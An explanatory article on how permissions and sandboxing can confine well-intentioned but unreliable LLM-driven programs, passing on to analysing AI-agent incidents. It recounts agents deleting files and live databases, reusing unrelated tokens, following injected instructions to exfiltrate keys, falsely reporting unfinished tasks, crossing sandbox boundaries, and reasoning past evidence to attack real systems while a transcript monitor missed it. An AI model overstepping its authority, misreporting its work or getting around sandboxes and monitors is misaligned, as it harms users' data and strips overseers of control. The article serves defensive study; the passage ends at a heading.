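# Self-confinement of well-intentioned but unreliable AI-driven software

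## How a program gets its permissions, and what changes when a language model drives it

Self-confinement is a computer security technique in which a running program permanently gives up some of its own permissions. An image converter, for instance, can open the picture it has to convert and then give up the ability to open any other file or use the network, so that a bug in the rest of its code can do little damage. OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system, provides two functions for this, pledge and unveil; Linux provides seccomp and Landlock. All of them suit ordinary software, in which a person has written every step. Many newer programs leave some of the steps to a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text, and the model's output determines at run time which files the program opens or which commands it runs. Even a well-intentioned author may therefore be unable to predict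 what an LLM-backed program will do.

### Processes, the kernel and system calls

A process is a running program. *The Kernel Abstraction*, a chapter of an operating-systems textbook, explains how the hardware restricts it. The processor has two modes, and in user mode it will not execute any instruction that could access the disk, the hardware settings or another process's memory. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in the unrestricted mode. A text editor or a web server runs in user mode, where it can do little by itself except compute on its own data. To open a file, use the network or start another program, it has to make a system call, a special instruction that transfers control to the kernel at a fixed entry point. The kernel then carries out the request or refuses it.

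Anyone who wants to limit a program will therefore start with its system calls. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) describes Janus, a confinement tool built on the assumption that a program can do little harm if its access to the operating system is restricted. Janus does not restrict what the program does within its own memory.

Whether a system call succeeds depends on whose process makes it. The kernel records which user started each process and what privileges the process holds. When a process calls `open()` on a file, the kernel compares that user's permissions with the file's and allows or denies access, as the introductory text *Privileges* explains. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, a new process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and its real user ID stays the same when it loads a different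 program. So if a user named Ana logs in and opens a command line, it runs under her ID, and normally so does every program she starts from it and every program those programs start.

A program Ana runs has access to her mail because she does, and nobody in this chain decides that this particular program should have it. As the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) puts it, "an application you run can do anything you can do".

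This is called ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. A Unix program that calls `open()` passes the file's name but no credential for that particular file, and the call succeeds or fails.

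*Paradigm Regained*, a companion paper by Miller and Shapiro from the same year, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game. But it runs with all the user's permissions, so it could search her email and sell what it finds without breaking any of the system's rules. The paper also compares two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the `cp` program receives only the two names. Because the user might type any name, `cp` must have permission to open every file she could name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes them to `cat` already open. `cat` also runs with all the user's permissions, but it doesn't need them. How much permission a program needs therefore depends partly on whether it receives names or things that are already open.

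### Least privilege, from inside and from outside

The classic remedy is least privilege, the principle that programs and users alike "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight design principles for protecting stored data that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973) had credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", so it was meant from the start for honest programs that go wrong.

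Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is to start from no access and list what the program may do. If the list omits something it needs, the program fails and somebody notices. With a list of prohibitions, an omission lets the access through, and possibly nobody ever finds out.

A Unix process starts with all of its user's permissions, and whoever wants it to have fewer must take them away. In *Make Least Privilege a Right (Not a Privilege)* (2005), Krohn, Efstathopoulos and colleagues argued that removing permissions is more cumbersome and error-prone than starting with none and adding them, and that this is why programmers praise least privilege but rarely practise it. Their own web server split its work among separate processes with few rights each, but the program that launched those processes had to run with full administrator rights, because Unix let only an administrator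 confine a process to one part of the file system.

External confinement means that a user, an administrator, a container or a virtual machine limits a program's permissions from outside. In Janus, a supervising process read a configuration file, which might include a rule allowing reads and writes under `/tmp`. It then watched the program's system calls and blocked any that no rule allowed. Goldberg and colleagues wanted to leave the program itself unchanged because they thought it hopeless to rewrite each large, buggy document viewer in a secure form.

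Self-confinement means that a process gives up permissions itself, through code that its developer wrote. The developer knows things an outsider has to guess, such as which files the program reads only in its first second. Krohn and colleagues wanted limits designed into programs for a related reason. They wrote that forcing a finished server into a restricted area "resembles stuffing an elephant into a taxicab", and that the unrelated scripts a web server runs in one process remain exposed to each other's bugs even then. But a user who relies on self-confinement has to take the developer's word that the code gives up permissions and does so correctly.

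Self-confinement in this sense has to be irreversible, but some ways of dropping permissions can be undone. Some Unix programs run with the rights of the program file's owner instead of those of the person who starts them. According to the Linux manual, such a program can drop the extra privileges and later regain them by switching its effective user ID. This is a sensible precaution against mistakes, but it offers much less protection against code that someone else has taken over, because that code can switch the ID back.

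### A program with a model inside

Suppose Ana installs a document sorter. Letters, bills and receipts arrive as text files in a folder called `Inbox`. The sorter reads each file and sends its text over HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol, to a company that runs a language model. It then saves a copy under a sensible name in a folder called `Sorted` and leaves the original where it is.

The sorter has two parts that are easy to confuse. The model runs on the provider's computers, takes in text and returns text. The harness is the ordinary code on Ana's machine that sends text to the model and acts on what comes back. A tool call is an action requested in the model's output for the harness to carry out. The sorter is a simple example of what the industry calls an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's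 definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The paper's account of the loop fits the sorter well. One pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. The harness assembles a list of messages: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (here `read_file` and `copy_file`), the task, and the text of `scan-0412.txt`, which turns out to be a water bill. It sends the list to the provider.
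2. The model returns a piece of structured text, something like `{"tool": "copy_file", "from": "/home/ana/Inbox/scan-0412.txt", "to": "/home/ana/Sorted/Bills/water-november.txt"}`. Nothing has happened on Ana's disk yet.
3. The harness parses this text, finds the name of a tool and two arguments, and runs the function that its developer wrote for `copy_file`.
4. That function makes system calls. It calls `open()` on the source for reading and `open()` on the destination for writing. Each time the kernel compares Ana's user ID with the permissions on the file or folder, and each time it agrees. The function then reads from one file and writes to the other, and a new file exists.
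5. The harness adds a line to the message list reporting success and sends the whole list back, and the model produces its next output.

The model holds no permissions on Ana's computer and can affect it only through the harness. When the harness opens a file, the kernel receives a request from one of Ana's processes. Nothing in the request indicates whether a developer chose the path last year or a model generated it a moment ago. This helps confinement, because a limit on the harness process also limits what the model can do on that machine.

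Reading a program's code reveals less about what it will do when a language model drives it. A conventional sorter might put every file with "invoice" in its name into `Bills`, and a patient reader could work out every path it would ever open. The LLM-backed sorter's code shows only that it will open whatever path the model's text contains. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that security policies normally come from a developer's intentions or from analysis of the code, and that for agents "there is no fixed program to analyze". They add that the same prompt can yield different outputs on different runs, so testing does not establish what the program will do either.

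The sorter's tools, like `cp`, take file names as text, so the process must hold permission for any file whose name might legitimately come up. When Ana starts the sorter in the normal way, it holds far more permission than that.

| | What the job needs | What the process can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | `Inbox`, plus the sorter's own code, libraries and settings | Every file Ana can read: the private keys she uses to log in to other machines, her stored mail, her browser's cookies and history |
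| Writing | New files in `Sorted` | Every file Ana can change, including the script her command line runs each time it starts |
| Network | The model provider, over HTTPS | Any server her computer can contact |
| Other programs | None | Any program she may run, with her permissions |

The usual file permissions do little to protect against the sorter. For example, Ana's system makes the private keys readable only by their owner, which keeps out every other user of the machine, but the sorter runs as the owner, so it can read them too.

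A careful developer would have the harness check each path and refuse anything outside the two folders. Better still, the harness could number the documents and have the model output "document 12, Bills", which brings the design closer to `cat` because the model never names a file. Both measures are worth taking, but neither reduces what the process is able to do, and the check works only if its code is correct. Janus, for example, refused every path containing `..`, the Unix notation for "one folder up", because a program can use it to climb out of its assigned folder. If a developer forgets this case, a program can get past the check. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all of them enforce their file-access rules at the same privilege level at which they process input. In such agents, a flaw in the input handling can also disable the file rules.

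### Prompt injection

Other people wrote most of what is in Ana's inbox, and the model reads all of it. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A user asks her agent to plan a five-day trip to Paris. The agent queries a flight-search service that an attacker has compromised, and the search result contains an instruction to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account. An agent without defences may make the payment.

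The model is vulnerable because it receives the user's request and the search result as text in one long list, and nothing in that list reliably separates instructions from information. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the old problem with computers that keep code and data in the same memory. Filtering out all outside instructions would not solve the problem, because agents need some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a tool's documentation, which has to influence the model's behaviour for the model to use the tool correctly.

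Security researchers call a program in the sorter's position a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues describe this as a program that handles authority from several sources and is manipulated into using it wrongly. The sender of a letter has no right to read Ana's private keys, but the sorter does, and text in the letter could manipulate it into misusing that right. Even without an attacker, the model can produce a wrong file path, and the kernel will accept it just the same.

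The developer of Ana's mail sorter meant it to sort her post and nothing else, so it is not malware. But people usually let a well-meant program run with all of its user's permissions because its author decided what it does, and here the author decided only part of it. Ana might also read on the developer's website that the sorter confines itself to two folders and one server as soon as it starts. How far she can rely on limits set by the program's own code is a separate question, and the answer may change if the model helps choose them.

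## What "well-intentioned but unreliable" means

A program is well-intentioned but unreliable if its author wrote it for a purpose its user accepts, but it may still take harmful actions that both would reject. If only the user would reject the actions, the program is malicious, as with a free game that copies the player's address book for its maker. If only the author would reject them, the user is misusing the program. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article by Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats misuse as a separate risk, and counts as misuse cases where people carelessly tell an agent to run a destructive command they don't understand. The damage may be the same as from an unreliable program, but the agent did what its user told it to do.

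The test is whether the two people would reject the action if they understood it, even if the user clicked "approve". Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless. But in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), testers caught a dangerous command in only 143 of 1,053 cases, so an approval is weak evidence that the user wanted the action.

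### Whose intent?

In an LLM-backed program, "intent" can mean the author's purpose, the model's trained disposition, or the instructions the model is currently following.

"Well-intentioned" refers to the author's purpose, which is what the developer of the harness wanted the program to do. The developer of Ana's sorter, for example, wanted it to file her letters. This purpose is a fact about the developer and stays the same while the program runs.

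The trained disposition is the set of tendencies the model acquired in training, such as finishing tasks, following instructions and refusing certain requests. The sorter's developer probably had no part in that training. A model is called misaligned if its disposition leads it to pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model screens the agent's actions in place of the user, the company wrote that it did not currently see misaligned models in practice, though it tests every release for misalignment. An honest developer could unknowingly build on a misaligned model, and the resulting program would still fit the definition.

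The instructions of the moment are whatever text the model is acting on. In the sorter, this includes the developer's standing instructions, Ana's request, and perhaps a sentence in somebody's letter. These instructions can change from one pass through the loop to the next.

Even good evidence about one of these is a poor guide to the others. Ana can learn something about the developer's purpose from his reputation and code, and something about the model's disposition from tests, but she can't tell from either what tomorrow's post will contain.

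Leaving misaligned models aside, such a program can fail in three ways. It can make a mistake, taking an action based on a false assumption that would have been acceptable if the assumption had been true. It can overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, by taking an action that serves the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. It can also be hijacked, which means the model follows instructions from someone who has no right to give them.

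### Mistakes

In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old code repository. It ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

`rm -rf` deletes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. The first three folders in the command belonged to the project, but `~/` stands for the user's entire home folder. The user lost the desktop, the documents and the file that stored the passwords, and could recover none of it. The case appears in Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026). Docker sells a sandbox for such agents, so it has an interest in alarming readers. The collection also includes a report by the developer Mike Wolak from two months earlier, when Claude Code had started a similar deletion at the top of the file system. Wolak's logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders, which his account could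 not change, but every file he owned was deleted.

Another common mistake is confusing the test and live environments. Developers usually keep a test copy of a system beside the live one, and the two can look almost identical from the command line. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test database and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

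*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports another Claude Code case, from September 2026, in which the agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletions to junctions, which are entries in one Windows folder that lead to another folder elsewhere. A program that follows junctions while deleting can empty folders that nobody meant it to touch. People make this mistake too, but at more than 400 files a second, even a user who was watching would have had little chance to step in.

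Some cases are hard to classify as either mistakes or overreach. In early 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop, and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files. According to Docker, it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, using commands that bypass the Trash. Davidov recovered them because Apple's cloud storage keeps deleted files for 30 days. The deletion was a mistake if the program misidentified the folder, but overreach if it deleted the photos to make the desktop tidier.

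### Overreach

The best-known case of overreach occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a Replit agent that builds applications from plain-language descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. Fortune (2025) reported from his posts that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had given the instruction eleven times, according to Docker, but it was only text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's system enforced it.

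The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database from an earlier state would not work, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, called this "unacceptable", and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. NDTV reported that he also offered a refund and promised an investigation.

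Much of what people repeat about this case, including the line that the agent had "panicked", comes from the agent's answers to Lemkin's questions. Those answers are weak evidence of why the deletion happened. A model asked to explain an action generates a plausible explanation, and here the agent's claim about the recovery was wrong. The deletion itself is better established because Masad confirmed it.

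A case from April 2026 is better documented because both the customer and the hosting company described it. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. Its founder had the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, at work on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying things out. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives his account of what followed:

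1. The agent ran into a credential that did not match.
2. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. The deletion required an API token, a string that authorises requests to Railway's systems. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it was valid for everything on the account.
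4. The agent sent a single request. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and the backups disappeared with it.

This took nine seconds. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, a Saturday, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. A few days later Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

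Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and the token, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that the set-up process had not made the choice obvious. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested this way.

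The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, it made a mistake as well as exceeding its authority. Better information about the volume would have saved the live database. But even if the guess had been right, the agent would have deleted something without being asked, using a credential that its owner had issued for another job.

Most overreach is less dramatic. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log of such cases, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. Both requests were vague, and the model chose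 the broader or riskier interpretation.

Companies sometimes deny that AI was the cause. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud division used Kiro, Amazon's own programming agent, to fix a small bug, and Kiro reportedly deleted and rebuilt an entire live environment. A service that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in one Chinese region. Amazon blamed "a misconfigured role", meaning overly broad permissions that someone had set, and said the same could have happened with any tool, according to Docker's account of press reports. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season, and the broadcaster TV4 blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

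Both explanations can be true. Someone gave the program too much permission, and the model then produced a command that used it. If Amazon is right about the role, narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whatever the model proposed.

### Hijacking

Ana's sorter reads letters from strangers, and Docker describes an experiment with a very similar arrangement. Matvey Kukuy, who runs the company Archestra.AI, sent an email to an inbox connected to an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. The email looked ordinary but contained hidden instructions. When the agent checked the inbox, it replied with a private key from the machine it was running on.

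Claude Cowork had a similar weakness. An outside party showed Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key for Anthropic's service. The model followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The program's network limits allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. The sorter depends on its model provider in the same way.

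Malicious instructions can also reach an agent through its legitimate user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked the colleague to run it. Along with routine set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter that compares the agent's actions with the user's request had nothing to detect, because the user had given the instruction without knowing what it contained. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have helped.

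Criminals have also used agents this way. In August 2025 attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a tool that programmers use to build software. The malicious code checked whether the victim's computer had Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. If so, it prompted that agent to search for passwords and keys, with options that switched off the agent's safety questions. According to Docker, investigators found over a thousand valid access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub in the stolen data. For a few minutes the agents followed the thieves' instructions, although the companies behind them had no part in the theft and nobody had altered the models.

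### *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such failures in a laboratory. They built six OpenClaw agents, four running on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with email, a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line, and could edit the files that held its own standing instructions. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

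The paper distinguishes an agent's owner, who sets it up and controls its permissions, from the model's provider and from non-owners, a term for everyone else who talks to the agent. In many of the eleven main case studies, an agent does what a non-owner asked.

In one of them, a non-owner told an agent named Ash a fictional password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. After more pressure, it suggested resetting the whole email account. The non-owner agreed twice, and Ash wiped its local email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the email with the secret was gone, but it was still on the mail provider's server.

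In another case, an email from a researcher to Ash had gone missing through a technical error. The researcher took advantage of this, told Ash that time was running out, and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash handed over 124 email records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine emails. A third test used an agent whose owner's mailbox contained a US Social Security number. The agent refused a direct request for the number, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number still included.

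Other cases include endless loops that used up computing resources, strangers who impersonated the owner, and unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another. Several times an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished.

Few of these attacks needed hidden text. In most, the stranger asked the agent to do something, sometimes giving a made-up reason, and the agent complied. Because prompt injection is only one way to hijack an agent, it makes sense to define hijacking by whether the person giving the instructions lacks the authority to give them.

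Shapira and colleagues set out to find concrete examples of vulnerabilities, not to estimate how often agents fail. They argue that one such example is enough to prove a vulnerability. The participants were trying to break the agents, and the software was at an early stage, with scheduled tasks that often failed to start. The paper also describes failed attempts, such as a request to help forge an email, which the agent refused. All the agents had very broad permissions, so the study does not measure how many of the failures narrower permissions would have prevented.

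### How often it happens

Cases like these attract attention because they are spectacular, but they do not show how many sessions end without trouble. A study that Docker attributes to the UK's AI Security Institute counted nearly 700 real cases in which models deceived users, evaded safeguards or disregarded instructions, and the number rose roughly fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. The number of people using agents and public interest in agents' failures probably also grew over those months, so the increase does not necessarily mean that individual sessions became riskier.

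Anthropic has published figures that come closer to a rate. The company examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in. Serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions are more likely than others to contain something harmful, so neither figure is the rate for all sessions. Comparing the two is more informative, although people who choose auto mode may also give the agent different work.

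Anthropic described overreach in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6. To test auto mode, a safeguard, it also gathered 52 real overreaching actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Auto mode missed about one in six. The collection is small because the model has to attempt something dangerous in real work, and someone then has to notice and record it. Anthropic does not report how many sessions the 52 actions came from, so they can't be used to estimate how often overreach happens.

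Ana therefore can't look up the chance that her sorter will do something harmful, but she can find out the worst possible outcome, because that depends on what the sorter can access.

### A sandbox for software that people broadly trust

jai, a free Linux tool from Stanford University, is meant for people in Ana's position. jai's *Security Model* describes the situation it addresses: "you have a tool you broadly trust but want to limit the damage". The damage its developers have in mind comes from bugs, mistakes and "overly eager file operations". They warn that truly malicious code may be able to escape, and point out that most of the horror stories about AI agents so far involve destroyed files.

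jai is external confinement. The user types `jai` in front of the command that starts the agent, as in `jai claude`, and the agent's own code stays as it is. The developers wanted this to be very easy. jai's *Run the agent. Keep your files* argues that nobody will bother with containment if it is more work than running the agent without protection.

In casual mode the agent runs under the user's ID and sees her home folder as usual. When it changes or deletes something there, jai stores the change separately and leaves the original untouched. In strict mode the agent runs as a different user with an empty home folder, so the kernel's ordinary permission check keeps it away from her private files.

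| | Casual mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the user's private files | Mostly possible; jai hides some sensitive ones, such as the folder for login keys | Blocked, except in folders the user grants |
| Changing or deleting files in the home folder | Originals stay safe outside the granted folders | Originals stay safe outside the granted folders |
| The folder where the agent starts, and any others the user grants | Fully exposed | Fully exposed |
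| Network | Open | Open |

A third mode, bare, combines the empty home folder with the user's own ID. It is for systems that keep home folders on a network drive and cannot run strict mode. In every mode, the agent cannot stop or inspect programs outside the sandbox.

The Reddit user had a Mac, and jai is for Linux. On a Linux machine, jai's casual mode would have protected the rest of the home folder from the same command, but not the repository where the agent started. Casual mode would not have helped PocketOS, where the agent read a token and sent a network request, because it allows both. Strict mode would have hidden the token only if the file was outside the folders Crane had granted access to. jai's developers recommend a proper container or virtual machine when an escape would have severe consequences, and they give production data as an example.

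If Ana ran the sorter in strict mode and granted it access to `Inbox` and `Sorted`, a malicious letter could no longer make it read her keys or her stored mail. The sorter could still delete all the documents in the two folders or send them to any server.

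## When a program without malice works around a restriction

When the kernel refuses to open a file, an ordinary program reports an error, crashes or retries. In an LLM-backed program, the model receives the refusal and can propose a different step. When the agent at PocketOS encountered a credential mismatch, it found another credential. Neither Crane nor the agent's makers wanted that, so the program still counts as well-intentioned but unreliable.

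A program can lack malice and still be persistent, trying another way when a limit blocks its first attempt. People who call a program well-intentioned often assume that a modest barrier will contain it, as jai's developers do when they offer a light sandbox for tools that users broadly trust. That assumption is reasonable for conventional software, where a bug doesn't cause the program to search for a way around a limit.

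### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AI models also took 19 actions against real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

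All of this happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where testers ask a model to attack a practice target. Anthropic's cases were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text.

The circumstances differed in ways that affect how much the models are to blame. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was meant to be sealed. In Anthropic's cases, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, but the model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access. The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The Claude models also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do.

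### What the companies concluded

OpenAI says its models were trying to complete the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises the company's technical report, which found that training may have reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly exploited their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and some earned a reward for it. Staff had also seen agents use the internet without permission a month before an alert in late June, and on-call staff then decided not to stop the evaluation.

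METR, an independent evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test calculated its scores. This is an unusual motive for breaking into a company, but it fits OpenAI's account. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so there is reason for some caution about any motive inferred from them.

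Anthropic changed its diagnosis within six weeks. In July it judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the prompt had given the models a false description of their environment. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, which here means explaining away evidence that the systems were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to achieve a narrow goal.

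In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment, in which it used the term "biased reasoning" for motivated reasoning. The company wrote that its July claims about what the models believed had been too strong, since its evidence was what the models had said about their beliefs.

The case that worries Anthropic most involves Mythos 5, a model that planned to release harmful software on what was in fact the public internet. Early in its written reasoning, the model noted that this would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and released the software. Fifteen outside machines installed it.

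To test whether the model could recognize outputs from real systems, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from that run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified about 1% as real in its reasoning. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret such evidence correctly, but usually didn't when doing so would have meant stopping.

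The other three models went wrong differently. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. The company had nearly the same name as the fictional target.

An internal research model ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it wasn't, and attacked several outside systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Anthropic took this as grounds for cautious optimism in July, but when researchers later replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

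An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own practice target and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test harness. The model tried to end the task seven more times, but between attempts it continued the exercise and gained control of a stranger's machine.

The findings above are Anthropic's own. The company has engaged METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

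### Workarounds in everyday tasks

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. That may be true of the severe cases, but *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) shows that milder ones do occur in other work. In most of the cases it reports, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the summer incidents.

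The September assessment includes a related test with simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system administration. A model could not finish any of the tasks without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Ana's sorter could easily face a task of this kind. Suppose she asks it to file every letter, but one letter's file is unreadable. A conventional sorter would skip that letter. An LLM-backed sorter with more tools might search her stored mail for another copy, though she never asked it to and might not notice.

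### Training a model on tasks it can cheat at

Anthropic suspects that part of the cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. If a task's scoring has a gap, the model can earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that is often rewarded for this may learn to treat obstacles as things to get around.

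The company tested the idea by training a model roughly the size of its Opus models on 80 flawed environments from its real training work. In each one, either a model had cheated during at least one training run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

Researchers then tested the resulting model in simulations based partly on the UK institute's tests and the Hugging Face attack. Another language model made up the result of every tool call, so no real system was at risk. For comparison, the researchers ran the same simulations on the model from before the extra training and on several of Anthropic's publicly available models.

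The model trained on flawed environments broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems, including some belonging to outsiders. In other evaluations, it tampered with how its own reward was calculated and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. None of the comparison models misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic found that an Opus 4.8 variant trained to cheat carried out a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

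The experiment is good evidence that cheating in training can make a model willing to do such things, but weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents. A normal training run contains a much smaller share of flawed environments than the experiment did. When Anthropic reviewed its environments in the spring, it flagged just over 10%, and some of those had other defects. Mythos 5 was also among the eight models that never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, although it was responsible for the most serious of Anthropic's real incidents. Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause.

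A decision during the training of Mythos 5 probably contributed too. Anthropic had early versions of environments that set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, though it had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions, which may be why. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the environments a mistake. Developers who train for persistence are responding to customers, who want agents to keep going when something small goes wrong.

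### Bad judgement, or as good as hostile?

On one reading, these were severe errors of judgement in pursuit of a goal the testers had set. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued anything beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. A human intruder who had got into a company's systems would be unlikely to try eight times to call off the job.

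The other reading starts from the defender's position. *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026), an analysis by the security company Rapid7, asks what happens when agents behave "less like a tool and more like an autonomous intrusion path". The owner of an attacked system cannot see the model's goal and has to repair the same damage whatever it was. BTW Media applies this to testing and argues that the question to settle before evaluations resume is whether network limits and monitoring keep a model away from outside systems, not whether the model can recognise that a system is real.

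A barrier with a gap will eventually fail against a program that tries one route after another, even if the program has good intentions. The model's sincerity can also make monitoring less effective. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

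But motive matters for the other defences. Clear instructions or an easy way to abandon the task may stop a program that has misjudged its situation, whereas malware would ignore both. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a model that assists with a harmful request because it missed the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognised the harm and assisted anyway.

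### Evidence that would tell them apart

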